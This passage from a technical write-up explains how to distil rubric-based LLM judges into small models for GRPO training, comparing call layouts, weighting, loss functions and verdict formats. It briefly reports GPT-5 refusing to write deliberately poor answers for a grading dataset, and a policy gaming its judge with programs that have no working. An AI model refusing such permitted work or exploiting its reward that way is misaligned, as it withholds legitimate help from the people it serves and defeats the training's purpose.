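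Another experiment by Pan and colleagues avoids this problem because it has no answer key. Three judges graded one model's responses to a set of instructions. When they scored the whole rubric in one call, without explanations, their estimates of the share of requirements met ranged from 55% to 80%. When they scored each requirement in a separate call, with explanations, the range narrowed to 62–74%. The choice of judge clearly mattered less in the second arrangement, but the experiment changed both factors together, and judges can agree on a wrong verdict.

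*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of twelve judges, found the opposite. When the judges explained their verdicts, separate calls scored 3.0 points lower than joint ones on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives each possible verdict equal weight. Without explanations, the difference was only 0.2 points. The criteria were broad qualities such as truthfulness, relevance and naturalness, whereas RubricEval's were specific requirements. Judges may find broad qualities easier to tell apart when they consider them together.

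Many teams split rubrics to avoid the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression pulls the marks for different qualities together. Rao and Callison-Burch and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) both give this as a reason for separate calls. Rao and Callison-Burch's tests varied the order of answer options, the worked examples and the number of judges, but did not compare separate calls with a single call. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that the halo effect in essay marking was no stronger in any language model than in the more affected of two human raters. The effect is real, but that hardly shows that separate calls are always better.

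The evidence does not favour one layout for every judge and rubric, so a team can grade a few hundred of its own responses in both layouts and have people check a sample of the criteria where the verdicts differ. If it chooses batches, it should keep related criteria together and use the same batches in the same order for every rollout in a group. Any effect that shifts all the group's scores equally will then cancel out in GRPO.

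The teacher and student can use different layouts. In Xie and colleagues' work, GPT-4o graded the whole rubric in one call, while the students judged one criterion at a time. This difference in layout, rather than the students' size, may explain some of their disagreement with GPT-4o, given that Qwen3-32B disagreed with itself on 11% of medical criteria.

A student can also learn to give in one call the verdicts that a judge would give by scoring each criterion in a separate call. The interference researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on its own separate verdicts, joined into one answer per response. Agreement between its single-call and separate-call verdicts on the science questions rose from 76.8% to 90.9%. Their own method, which trains the model on answers it writes during training, reached 90.0%. Greater consistency did not always make the judge more accurate. After Qwen3-8B was trained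 with that method, its agreement with GPT-4.1 on medical criteria, when grading the whole rubric in one call, fell from 77.3% to 73.1% because it had learned to copy its separate verdicts, which were worse. A student trained on a stronger teacher's separate verdicts would have a better judge to copy.

### Criteria that overlap

Scoring criteria in separate calls can't prevent double counting when the criteria overlap. If two of ten equally weighted criteria both require a warning about side effects, omitting it lowers the score by 0.2 instead of 0.1, whether the criteria are scored together or separately. Splitting broad criteria into finer ones increases this risk. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) split any criterion that more than two of eight sample responses met, which raised the average number of criteria per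 rubric from 7.4 to about 20. They then removed near-duplicates and gave lower weights to criteria whose verdicts were correlated.

The weights are w = Σ^(−1/2)·1, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the verdicts and 1 is a column of ones. Suppose there are three criteria with unit variance, and the first two have a correlation of 0.8 but are uncorrelated with the third. The formula gives each of the first two a weight of 1/√1.8, or about 0.75, and the third a weight of 1. The correlated pair then makes up 60% of the total weight, compared with 67% under equal weighting. The calculation requires a set of verdicts but no human labels.

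With GPT-4o as the judge, these weights predicted 73.7% of about 10,200 human choices between two responses, compared with 71.2% for equal weights. The finer rubrics increase the number of criteria from 7.4 to 20, which requires 2.7 times as many separate calls, although with prefix caching the judge reads only about 28% more tokens in the 1,500-token example.

### One mark for the whole rubric

Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted sum of separate verdicts explicit aggregation. Their best-performing variant, the single mark out of ten, uses implicit aggregation. It also needs the least compute, because the judge reads 1,900 tokens and writes only a few. It is hard to tell why this variant did better, because the explicit version differed in several ways. It used separate calls and hand-set weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. The implicit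 version may have done better because the judge chose its own weighting, because it read the criteria together, or both.

With sixteen rollouts and only ten possible marks, some rollouts must tie, and GRPO treats tied rollouts as equally good. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, made a similar scale finer by averaging the possible marks, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it. A judge that put 60% on 7 and 40% on 8 would return 7.4. In this layout, each teacher label is also a single number instead of ten verdicts, which gives the student less to learn from and makes the teacher's mistakes harder to find.

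Gunjal and colleagues also tested whether rubrics help small judges. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with four judges, each of which gave marks out of ten with and without the rubric. The policies scored as follows on medical prompts:

| Judge | Without rubric | With rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 22.0% | 26.7% |
| Qwen-14B-Instruct | 24.9% | 25.0% |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 25.4% | 26.2% |
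| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3% | 27.9% |

The smallest judge gained the most, and with rubrics it beat the 14- and 32-billion-parameter judges. This suggests that differences of a point or two are noise, but a gain of 4.7 points is probably real.

Rubrics may improve a judge less once it has been fine-tuned for the task. Liu and colleagues measured agreement between the marks of a 14-billion-parameter judge and those of gpt-oss-120B, on a chance-corrected scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Adding rubrics raised agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 for the judge without fine-tuning, but only from 87.8 to 89.7 for the fine-tuned judge. The marks were for general helpfulness and accuracy. Fine-tuning is less likely to replace a rubric that supplies facts the judge lacks, such as the right dose for a particular patient.

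### Comparing responses in pairs

All of these layouts are pointwise, meaning the judge scores one response at a time. A pairwise judge instead reads two responses and picks the better one, and each rollout's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. Comparing every pair among k rollouts takes k(k − 1)/2 calls. That is 28 calls for a group of eight and 120 for a group of sixteen, whereas a pointwise judge that scores the whole rubric in one call needs only 8 and 16.

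Each pairwise call is also longer. With a 500-token prompt, two 1,000-token responses and a 400-token rubric, the judge reads 2,900 tokens per comparison. Without caching, comparing every pair in a group of eight takes 81,200 tokens, 5.3 times the 15,200 for pointwise grading. Liu and colleagues, who also used groups of eight, found that training took roughly six times as long with a pairwise judge on the same hardware, so they did not run larger experiments.

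Pairwise grading is also harder to overlap with the rollouts, because a comparison can't start until both responses are finished. When the last of eight rollouts ends, seven comparisons remain, one with each of the other responses.

Existing pairwise judges are unreliable, which makes the extra calls harder to justify. Xie and colleagues tested Rubric-RM, a model trained to choose between two responses with the help of a rubric, on pairs of science answers. They could read only 73% of the verdicts from its 4-billion-parameter version and 40% from its 8-billion-parameter version. Of the readable verdicts, 67% and 52%, respectively, agreed with GPT-4o's preference. A 1.7-billion-parameter pointwise judge agreed with GPT-4o on 89% of all pairs, though it had the advantage of being trained on GPT-4o's verdicts for similar questions.

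Pairwise grading takes fewer calls if each rollout is compared with one fixed answer, since a group of eight then needs only eight calls. Liu and colleagues did this with answers from GPT-4o to track progress during training. This comparison gives a crude reward because each rollout can only win or lose. If all eight rollouts win or all eight lose, the prompt provides no learning signal for GRPO.

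## Collecting the large judge's labels and fine-tuning the small model

After deciding how many criteria go into each judge call, a team chooses responses, has the teacher judge grade them, holds back some questions for testing, trains the student on the rest and keeps the best checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training). Teams were fine-tuning open models as judges before rubric rewards became common. The earlier examples that Xie and colleagues cite include JudgeLM and Prometheus, which grades responses against a rubric in its prompt.

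### Choosing the responses

The student can learn a criterion only if some training responses meet it and others fail it. If every training response keeps its units consistent, a student that always answers "yes" to that criterion makes no errors on it in training, then misses every unit error in the policy's rollouts. Middling responses are especially useful because GRPO compares rollouts from the same policy, and these are often close in quality.

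Xie and colleagues built one dataset, PointRubric, to cover the whole range. They started with 3,000 questions from OpenRubrics, a public collection of prompts with rubrics. GPT-4o rewrote each rubric as two hard criteria worth 3 points each and four soft ones worth 1 point each, for a total of 10. Each question then got four responses:

| Response | How the model was prompted | Mean score out of 10 |
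|---|---|---|
| Full-score | Satisfy every criterion | 10.00 |
| Unguided | Answer the question, with no rubric shown | 8.47 |
| Partial | Satisfy about half the criteria and ignore the rest | 6.39 |
| Low-score | Sound authoritative but miss the question | 0.89 |

The team kept a question only if its full-score response received a 10, its low-score response received 3 or less, and at least one response scored between 2 and 8. Only 1,042 questions met these criteria. GPT-5 often refused to write bad answers or failed to make them bad enough, so the team used GPT-4o.

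Responses this extreme make grading too easy. A judge that could only recognise the off-topic, low-score response could answer "no" to every criterion for that response and "yes" to every criterion for the other three, without reading any of the criteria. Based on the mean scores, it would be right on 91% of the criterion weight for the low-score response, 100% for the full-score one, 85% for the unguided one and 64% for the partial one, an average of 85%.

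The other dataset, RaR-Science-Static, is closer to what a judge scores in reinforcement learning. It has 1,500 science questions, each with the original reference answer and one response from Qwen3-4B. The team later trained the base version of the same model as the policy, so half the responses probably resembled the policy's output.

That resemblance seems to matter. Xie and colleagues tested one student, a classifier built on Qwen3-1.7B, with a larger set that added responses from Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. The student's macro-F1 fell from 0.835 to 0.741. Half the responses in the larger set were the original ones, so the student probably did worse than 0.741 on the new ones.

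The policy's writing also changes during training. In Xie and colleagues' main run, the policy's average rubric score rose from 0.232 to 0.643, so labeling only the starting policy's answers would have provided few examples of good answers. Liu and colleagues instead sought breadth by drawing training responses from a pool of many models and excluding the part of the dataset that a single Llama model had written.

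A reasonable mixture for a particular run would be several responses per prompt from the starting policy, some from a stronger model or the end of an earlier run, and a few with deliberate faults. The team should sample them at the temperature it will use in training. Xie and colleagues generated their Qwen3-4B responses by always taking the most probable token, but they sampled their reinforcement learning rollouts at temperature 1, which made the rollouts more varied.

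### Collecting the labels

Xie and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to write one line per criterion, with a short justification followed by "Yes" or "No", but trained the students only on the verdicts. Justifications can still be worth requesting, since Pan and colleagues found that explanations made GPT-4.1 a more accurate judge. A team that stores them can also decide later whether to train the student to write them.

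Grading all 3,000 science responses took 4.11 million tokens and cost $14.53, or about half a cent per response. Of that, $11.62 went to the 2,400 responses for training and development, which produced 18,032 labels. Grading a separate set of 500 responses cost $2.43 and produced 3,766 labels. These were used to train the classifier that later served as the reward judge, so $2.43 is not the cost of a fine-tuned judge.

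Both sets cost about 64 cents per thousand labels, roughly five times what Rao and Callison-Burch paid per verdict when they called Gemini 3 Flash directly during training. A cheaper teacher can therefore cut the labeling bill a good deal, but the bill is small anyway. Even at half a cent each, labeling the 164,000 responses in Liu and colleagues' training set would cost only about $800.

Some of the large judge's labels will be wrong, and a team can filter out some of them if it has other information about the responses. *Think-with-Rubrics* (Yu, Xu et al., 2026) distilled Qwen3-32B into Qwen3-8B using pairs of responses from OpenRubrics, which records the better response in each pair. The teacher graded both responses on every criterion, and the researchers kept its output only if it agreed with the recorded preference.

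This filter catches a wrong verdict only if it changes which response wins. If the correct scores are 0.8 and 0.4 and each of ten criteria is worth 0.1, the teacher could make three mistakes in favour of the weaker response and still pass. The filter probably also removes many close pairs, because one mistake is enough to reverse their order, and the student most needs training on those pairs.

#### Partly met criteria

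The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* first sorted verdicts into three categories, "fully satisfied", "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied", worth 1, 0.5 and 0. Strong models agreed less on the middle category, both with one another and with human experts. It therefore reduced the three categories to two when computing rewards, counting a partly met requirement as unmet and a partly committed fault as committed.

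The change can reverse the sign of a reward. Suppose a research report partly meets a requirement worth 4 points and partly commits a fault worth −2. With three categories it earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, and with two it earns 0 − 2 = −2.

The team describes this as a rule for rewards, not as a change to the labels that trained its judge. Another team could merge the categories before training so that the student doesn't have to learn a distinction its teachers disagree on. It should still keep the original labels in case the stricter rule proves too harsh.

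#### Labels from people

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) used human labels. Annotators checked each response against every criterion and wrote a justification for each verdict. In one example, the user asked for hiking trails with headings in bold, italics and underline. The annotator noted that the headings were only bold and answered "no".

The later steps are the same as in distillation. Training on human labels avoids copying a teacher model's mistakes, but people make their own, and collecting tens of thousands of written justifications from them takes far more work than calling a model. The judge here was Llama 4 Maverick, which is not a small model, so the results show how the training can help a judge but not how well a small judge would perform.

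### Splitting and formatting the data

All responses to a question should go into the same data split. If three graded answers to the collision-time problem are in the training set and a fourth is in the test set, the student may learn that answers near 1.67 × 10⁻¹² seconds pass and grade the fourth by looking for that number. Its test score would then overstate how well it grades new questions.

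Xie and colleagues split both datasets by question:

| | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointRubric | 417 | 104 | 521 |
| RaR-Science-Static | 1,000 | 200 | 300 |

The development questions are for choosing between checkpoints, so the team can leave the test questions untouched until the end.

If the policy will train on the same prompts the teacher labelled, some memorization of them helps the judge. The test score then understates the judge's accuracy on those prompts. Liu et al. and Yu et al. both kept the judge's training prompts separate from the policy's, which gives a cleaner experiment. A team that needs a good judge for only one set of prompts could label responses to those prompts and hold back a few for testing.

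Splitting the training and test data by question doesn't remove cues that run through a whole dataset. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) fine-tuned two models, with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, to find the step at which an AI agent's task went wrong. No group of tasks appeared in both training and test, yet the fine-tuned judges each found the labelled step in at least 310 of 311 test records. Before training, the smaller one had found only 5.5%. A judge with scores this high may be relying on a cue in the text instead of comparing the steps with one another, so the study also tested judges on altered records, such as ones with some text paraphrased.

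Each of Xie and colleagues' training examples covers a whole rubric, so the 2,000 training responses in RaR-Science-Static make 2,000 examples containing about 15,000 verdicts. The same labels could instead make about 15,000 examples with one criterion each, but the model would then have to process each response seven or eight times.

The fine-tuning examples should have the same format the small judge will use during reinforcement learning, including the order of the criterion and the response, the wording of pitfalls, and the exact words for the verdict.

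### The training loss

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the student's parameters θ to reduce a number called the loss. If the input is x and the teacher's verdict v is a single token, the loss for one example is

L = −log p_θ(v | x)

The loss is 0.22 when the student gives the teacher's verdict a probability of 0.8, and 3.0 when it gives 0.05, so confident mistakes add much more to the loss. If the teacher returns a probability q of "yes" instead of a verdict, and the student's probability of "yes" is p, the loss becomes −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is lowest when p equals q.

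For a list of m verdicts, the loss is a sum:

L = −Σⱼ log p_θ(vⱼ | x, v₁, …, vⱼ₋₁), for j = 1 to m

The student sees the earlier verdicts when it predicts each new one. During training these come from the teacher, but in use they come from the student itself, so one mistake can lead to others. The student can also learn to rely on the earlier verdicts instead of judging the response against each criterion. If good responses usually pass every criterion, a run of "yes" verdicts is a strong hint that the next one is "yes" too, whatever the criterion.

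If the student has to write a reason r of T tokens before its verdict, the loss has two parts:

L = −Σₜ log p_θ(rₜ | x, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁) − log p_θ(v | x, r), for t = 1 to T

The reason makes up most of this sum. If the student gives each of 40 reason tokens a probability of 0.5, they contribute 27.7 to the loss, while a verdict with a probability of 0.8 contributes 0.22, less than 1% of the total. Most of the training signal then concerns the teacher's wording. A team can give the verdict more weight by multiplying its term by a constant, but the benefit is limited because the student makes its judgement mainly while writing the reason. Once it has written that the response never converts the velocity, the verdict is almost certain to be "no".

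In all three versions, the loss should cover only the desired output. Each input may contain 1,900 tokens while each list contains only ten verdicts, so including the input in the loss would mostly train the student to write questions and answers.

### Whether to train on reasons

Including reasons in the training data can help the student learn why a response failed, but it also makes each example longer and reduces the verdict's share of the loss. Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence*, compared the two kinds of target on a task much like rubric grading. Qwen3.5-9B read a contract and decided whether it supported, contradicted or did not mention each of 17 fixed statements. The correct verdicts came from human records.

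| Training | Accuracy | Average target length | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.747 | – | – |
| Verdict only | 0.896 | 71 characters | about 2.6 |
| Verdict with reasons and quotations | 0.797 | 1,294 characters | about 9.7 |

Training on verdicts alone improved accuracy three times as much as training that included reasons, and took about a quarter of the computing time. However, the reasons may have contained little new information for the student, because they did not come from a much better judge. The student generated about 80% of them itself, and a 31-billion-parameter model generated the rest. The team kept only the reasons that led to the recorded verdict.

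The fixed statements also gave verdict-only training an advantage, because a student can easily learn each statement's most common verdict from labels alone. A lookup table that gave those verdicts and ignored the contract scored 0.659. Rubric criteria are usually written for one prompt, so a student has less to memorise. The study used only one random seed per method, although a second run with reasons, which made two passes through the data instead of one, reached almost the same accuracy (0.796).

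Liu and colleagues found that reasons from a strong teacher help. They trained two sets of judges to think before giving a mark. Half first learned to reproduce the reasoning of gpt-oss-120B and then went through reinforcement learning. The others went straight to reinforcement learning, with access to the teacher's marks but not its reasoning. Agreement with the teacher, on a chance-corrected scale with a maximum of 100, was as follows:

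| Student | With the teacher's reasoning | Reinforcement learning only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 85.94 | 85.10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.34 | 85.99 |

The reasoning raised the larger student's agreement by 3.4 points and the smaller student's by less than a point. These gains are modest for so much extra text, but the policies trained on these judges differed much more than one would expect from the agreement figures.

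*Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (2025) uses written explanations only during training. The teacher, Gemini 2.5 Flash, receives the correct label and writes two to five sentences justifying it, without stating the label. The student has a separate classification layer for its answer, so it doesn't need to write an explanation when it is used. However, a teacher given a wrong label will justify that too, so if the labels come from another model, the team loses a chance to notice that model's mistakes.

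### Training settings and checkpoints

The recipes differ most in the amount of data and in whether reinforcement learning follows the supervised stage.

| Recipe | Student | Source of labels | Data for supervised training | Desired output | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen3, 0.6B to 8B | GPT-4o | 1,668 or 2,000 responses | List of verdicts | No |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | A 2,000-item set, before filtering | Verdicts for the whole rubric | No |
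| He and colleagues | Llama 4 Maverick | People | About 5,000 prompts | Justification and verdict for each criterion | Yes, about 14,000 prompts |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3, 1.7B to 14B | gpt-oss-120B | About 164,000 responses | A mark from 0 to 9, with or without reasoning | Only for judges that reason |

The *Step-DeepResearch* judge, which learned from explanations as well as scores, also went through both stages. The team's description gives no model size, number of examples or agreement figure, so it shows that a large project relied on this method but not how accurate the judge was. The team justifies using a smaller judge by reporting that, in its experience, better rubrics often improved agreement with human experts more than a stronger judge model did.

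Xie and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small addition to them. The model replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are narrow matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W has 16.8 million parameters, while B and A with a rank of 16 have about 131,000 between them, or 0.8% as many. Training fewer parameters saves memory, and a team can store several judges as small add-ons to one model.

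They trained for three epochs (passes through the data), with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ on PointRubric and 1 × 10⁻⁴ on the science data. Yu and colleagues trained for 200 steps of 32 examples at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵. Liu and colleagues used the same rate with batches of 128. Their judges did best after one or two epochs if they gave only a mark, and after two or three if they reasoned first. LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than training all the parameters, so these rates aren't directly comparable.

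One epoch of Liu and colleagues' supervised training took about 10 hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 80 GPU-hours, which is more than the 71 GPU-hours that a faster judge would save in the 800-step run considered earlier. But most teams will need far less data. If training time is proportional to the number of examples, 2,000 responses would take about one GPU-hour per epoch.

A student trained for too many steps can start to memorise its examples, so a team should test several checkpoints on the development questions. Xie and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the lowest development loss. This is sensible if the student outputs only verdicts, but when it also writes reasons, most of the loss reflects wording, so agreement with the teacher's verdicts is a better guide.

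Checkpoints also have to be tested often enough to provide a choice of models. On PointRubric, 1,668 examples in batches of 32 make about 52 steps per epoch and 156 steps in total, but the listed settings save and test a checkpoint every 200 steps. Unless there were other checks, training would have ended before the first one, leaving only the final model. On the science data, the 8-billion-parameter judge trained for about 375 steps, with a check every 50.

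### Adding reinforcement learning

After supervised training, the student can practise grading and receive a reward for matching the label. Liu and colleagues used GRPO, with eight attempts at grading each response. If the teacher's mark is s and the student's is ŝ, the reward is

r = (81 − (ŝ − s)²) / 81

and an answer without a valid mark gets −1. The number 81 is the largest possible squared error on a scale from 0 to 9. A perfect mark earns 1, a mark that is off by two earns 0.95, and even one that is off by five earns 0.69.

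Malformed answers therefore dominate the advantages in any group that contains them. Suppose four attempts give the right mark, three are off by two and one is malformed. The advantages are +0.41 for a right mark, +0.33 for a mark off by two and −2.64 for the malformed answer. The student learns to finish its answers properly but hardly learns to prefer the right mark. If the malformed attempt had been right instead, the advantages would be +0.77 for right marks and −1.29 for marks off by two, which would give the student a clear signal to grade more accurately.

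After supervised training, 5 to 10% of the student's answers were malformed, often because it repeated itself or did not stop. If failures are independent, 34 to 57% of groups of eight answers would contain at least one malformed answer. Reinforcement learning cut the rate of malformed answers to below 1%, and Liu and colleagues attribute most of the improvement from this stage to better formatting.

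Fixing the formatting this way took a lot of compute. One hundred steps took about 20 hours on 32 GPUs, or 640 GPU-hours, and the best checkpoints came after 100 to 200 steps. Limiting the length of the reasoning and then forcing the student to give a valid mark might take less compute. This would guarantee an answer, but the mark may be poor if the reasoning was cut off or repetitive.

He and colleagues got more from their second stage. The reward was the share of criteria on which the judge agreed with the human label. They measured agreement with people on held-out responses by F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms:

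| Judge | F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, untrained as a judge | 0.515 |
| After supervised training | 0.656 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.728 |
| o3-mini, for comparison | 0.723 |

Reinforcement learning added about half as much improvement as supervised training had. It also used almost three times as many prompts, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data. A fairer test would have been to continue supervised training on those prompts, since they had human labels too.

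The difference between the two rewards may explain the contrast with Liu and colleagues. Under the reward used by He and colleagues, every wrong verdict subtracts the same amount, so two mistakes on ten criteria lower the reward by 0.2. In Liu and colleagues' formula, a mark that is off by two lowers the reward by only 0.05, far less than the penalty for a malformed answer. A team that adopts this formula could reduce that penalty once most answers are valid.

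### What fine-tuning gained

Liu and colleagues report the clearest gain from fine-tuning, which raised Qwen3-14B's agreement with gpt-oss-120B by 46 points without rubrics and by 29 with them. They also trained Qwen3-8B to choose between two responses, and its accuracy rose from 79.8% to 90.0% without reasoning and from 85.0% to 94.8% with it. The test responses came from the same collection as the training data, so agreement could be lower on responses from a new policy.

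Yu and colleagues raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 86.3% to 93.2% with a much smaller dataset. They call this accuracy on rubric judgements, but OpenRubrics has labels only for which response is better, not for individual criteria. These figures may therefore measure how often the model picks the better of two responses, which is easier than judging every criterion correctly.

Xie and colleagues had mixed results from fine-tuning. The table gives before-and-after scores for students that write out a verdict. PointRubric scores are accuracy weighted by each criterion's points, and the science scores are macro-F1, so the two sets of scores are not on the same scale.

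| Student | PointRubric, before | PointRubric, after | Science, before | Science, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.370 | 0.560 | 0.413 | 0.607 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.518 | 0.902 | 0.443 | 0.708 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.790 | 0.808 | 0.496 | 0.673 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.888 | 0.846 | 0.609 | 0.642 |

On PointRubric, fine-tuning raised the 1.7-billion-parameter student's score by 38 points, and it overtook models several times its size. But a judge that always answered "yes" would score about 0.64, which is more than the student's 0.518 before training. Much of the gain could come from learning to give a usable answer and to recognise off-topic responses, which together would be enough to score 0.85. Only this student scored above 0.85 after fine-tuning.

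The science responses lack such an easy contrast, and no fine-tuned student scored above 0.708 on them. Before training, the 1.7-billion-parameter student was far too lenient. It wrongly passed 33.7% of all criteria and wrongly failed only 4.2%. For example, when asked for the main process that releases energy in stars, one response named the fusion of hydrogen into helium but did not explain that fusion converts mass into energy, as one criterion required. The student still marked that criterion as met, apparently because the topic matched.

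Some of the improvement on science may therefore come from the student answering "no" more often. That is easier to learn than checking whether a response contains a particular explanation, which may take more than a few thousand examples. A team can test for this by counting wrongly passed and wrongly failed criteria separately. If wrong passes fall and wrong fails rise by a similar amount, the student has mainly become stricter.

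### Why the largest student got worse

Fine-tuning lowered the 8-billion-parameter student's PointRubric score from 0.888 to 0.846. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.876–0.899 and 0.828–0.862, do not overlap, so the choice of test questions probably doesn't explain the drop. But the intervals don't account for differences between training runs, and Xie and colleagues report only one fine-tuned model for each size and dataset. They don't suggest a cause for the drop.

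In training, the student saw the whole rubric and wrote a list of "Yes" and "No" verdicts. In the test, it saw only one criterion, placed before the response, and had to write 1 or 0 inside a box. It also had no earlier verdicts to use as hints, whereas in a list of six, each verdict after the first follows others that may help predict it.

A second test of the same model supports this explanation. When the team put the criterion after the response and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly, fine-tuning lowered the score only from 0.907 to 0.895. The student seems to have kept most of its ability to judge but become worse at giving its judgments in the boxed format. Yu and colleagues' student was the same size, graded whole rubrics in both training and use, and improved.

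But the mismatch can't fully explain the result, because the 1.7-billion-parameter student had the same change of format and gained 38 points. When Xie and colleagues compared its probabilities of "Yes" and "No" instead, its score fell from 0.766 to 0.713, whereas it would have risen if the boxed format were the problem. Small changes of prompt also do little harm in some tasks. Nayakanti and colleagues' student had an accuracy of 0.896 on a prompt that also asked for evidence, against 0.899 on the prompt it was trained on. But it answered one question at a time with both prompts, so the change was smaller than in Xie and colleagues' test.

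Overtraining is another possibility. The larger student already did well before fine-tuning, so 1,668 examples could improve it only a little, and three epochs at a fairly high learning rate could make it worse. If there was no checkpoint before the end of training, the team could not have gone back to an earlier, better version. The same student improved slightly on the science data, where checks were more frequent.

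To find the cause of a similar drop, a team should first test the student in the exact format used for training. If the score recovers, the format caused the drop, and the team can retrain on examples with one criterion each, using the labels it already has. If the score stays low, the team should try a lower learning rate and save checkpoints several times per epoch. It should also include the untrained model in the comparison, because the untrained 8-billion-parameter model was a better judge than the fine-tuned one on PointRubric.

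## Choosing how the small judge gives its verdict: reasoning, one token or a classifier

The same small model can give its verdict in four ways. From slowest to fastest, it can write out its reasoning and then a verdict, write only the verdict, provide the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" without writing anything, or pass its internal activations to a small classifier called a probe. The model has to read the prompt, the response and the criterion in all four cases, but how much it writes afterwards differs.

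### Reasoning before the verdict

A judge that reasons first can work through a calculation or look for a required detail before giving its verdict. To measure how much this helps, Liu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120B grade responses at three levels of reasoning effort, then fine-tuned a Qwen3-8B judge on the reasoning from each level. Each judge gave one mark from 0 to 9 per response. The table applies the judges' average output lengths to a training step with 512 rollouts and ten criteria per rubric, at 20 milliseconds per token.

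| Average reasoning | Agreement with teacher | Writing time per answer | Tokens per step, one call per response | Tokens per step, one call per criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 tokens | 79.88 | 0.9 s | 22,000 | 221,000 |
| 200 tokens | 85.99 | 4.0 s | 103,000 | 1.0 million |
| 982 tokens | 89.34 | 19.6 s | 503,000 | 5.0 million |

Lengthening the reasoning from 43 to 200 tokens raised agreement by 6.1 points, and lengthening it to 980 tokens added only 3.4 more. Length may not explain all of the first gain, because the judge with the shortest reasoning also had fewer training examples. The team kept only responses that got the same mark at high effort, which left that judge with 125,000 examples, compared with about 165,000 for the other two.

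If the policy's responses average 1,000 tokens, the judge with the longest reasoning writes almost as much as the policy. Liu and colleagues gave four machines to the policy and four to the judge. A judge that reasoned about each criterion in a separate call would need about 2,500 calls running in parallel to finish in 40 seconds, assuming the same length per call. Liu's team let its judges write up to 4,096 tokens. At about 50 tokens per second, reaching that limit would take 82 seconds, however many calls ran in parallel.

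Fine-tuning reduces the benefit of reasoning, at least as measured by agreement. A fine-tuned Qwen3-14B that wrote only the mark scored 87.8, higher than the 8-billion-parameter judge scored with 200 tokens of reasoning. Without training, very small models may not benefit from reasoning at all. Qwen3-1.7B did no better in its reasoning mode because it often skipped the reasoning.

### One token, or the probabilities behind it

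Before a model writes "Yes" or "No", it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A written verdict throws those numbers away. Token-probability scoring keeps two of them. The judge's prompt stops where the answer would begin, and a program reads the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" at that position:

p = sigmoid(log P(Yes) − log P(No)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This is the same as P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)). Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60 and "No" 0.20, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other tokens. The log probabilities differ by log 3, or about 1.10, so p = 0.75.

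Reading the probabilities takes no longer than writing a one-token verdict, and no answer can be malformed. It also gives finer rewards. Take four rollouts for the collision-time exercise that clearly meet every criterion except the one about converting the velocity. With the guessed weights of 5 for that criterion and 22 in total, the scores are:

| Rollout | p for the velocity criterion | Score from yes/no verdicts | Score from probabilities | Advantage from probabilities |
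|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.773 | 0.875 | +1.41 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.773 | 0.841 | +0.47 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.773 | 0.795 | −0.78 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.773 | 0.784 | −1.09 |

With yes/no verdicts, all four rollouts tie and GRPO gets no training signal from the prompt. Such ties are common because ten equally weighted criteria allow only eleven different scores. Using the judge's probabilities breaks the tie, which helps if rollout A really came closer to meeting the criterion, for example by mentioning that the two velocities differ. If the differences in probability are only noise, yes/no verdicts are safer.

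*Reinforcement Learning-based Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shen, Tu and Wang, 2026) used this kind of score to train small models on school maths. The judge was Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning. It read a question and a short Python program and judged only whether the program solved the problem. Scores below 0.35 became zero.

The first test of the judge used 200 questions each from the GSM8K and SVAMP test sets, with one correct and one incorrect program per question. The judge scored the correct program higher for 88% of the GSM8K questions and 93% of the SVAMP questions. Scoring each program by the average log-probability that the same model assigned to its tokens favored the correct one for 81.5% and 79%, respectively.

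The single-token reward was nearly as useful as the true answers. A policy with 125 million parameters started at 21.8% on GSM8K and reached 30.5% when trained on rewards from the true answers. It reached 29.2% when trained on the same questions with only the judge's scores, and 33.1% with the judge's scores on about 385,000 questions that had no answers.

A policy with 350 million parameters collapsed when the judge's score was its only reward. In such failures, policies produced programs with no working, and the judge scored these well above genuine but incorrect attempts. Adding rewards based on the true answers stabilised training. Giving zero to any program shorter than four lines helped in one setting but lowered performance in runs that had not collapsed.

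### Reading the verdict from hidden states

As a language model reads, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. A probe uses one of these lists to predict the verdict. Xie and colleagues built theirs as follows:

1. They put the prompt, the response and one criterion into a text that ends by asking whether the response satisfies the criterion.
2. They ran the unchanged model and kept the hidden state of the last token at one layer. In these models each token can draw only on earlier ones, so the last token is the only one that can draw on everything.
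3. They rescaled each number using its mean and standard deviation in the training examples, which gives a list h.
4. The probe computes p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where w holds one weight per number and b is a constant.
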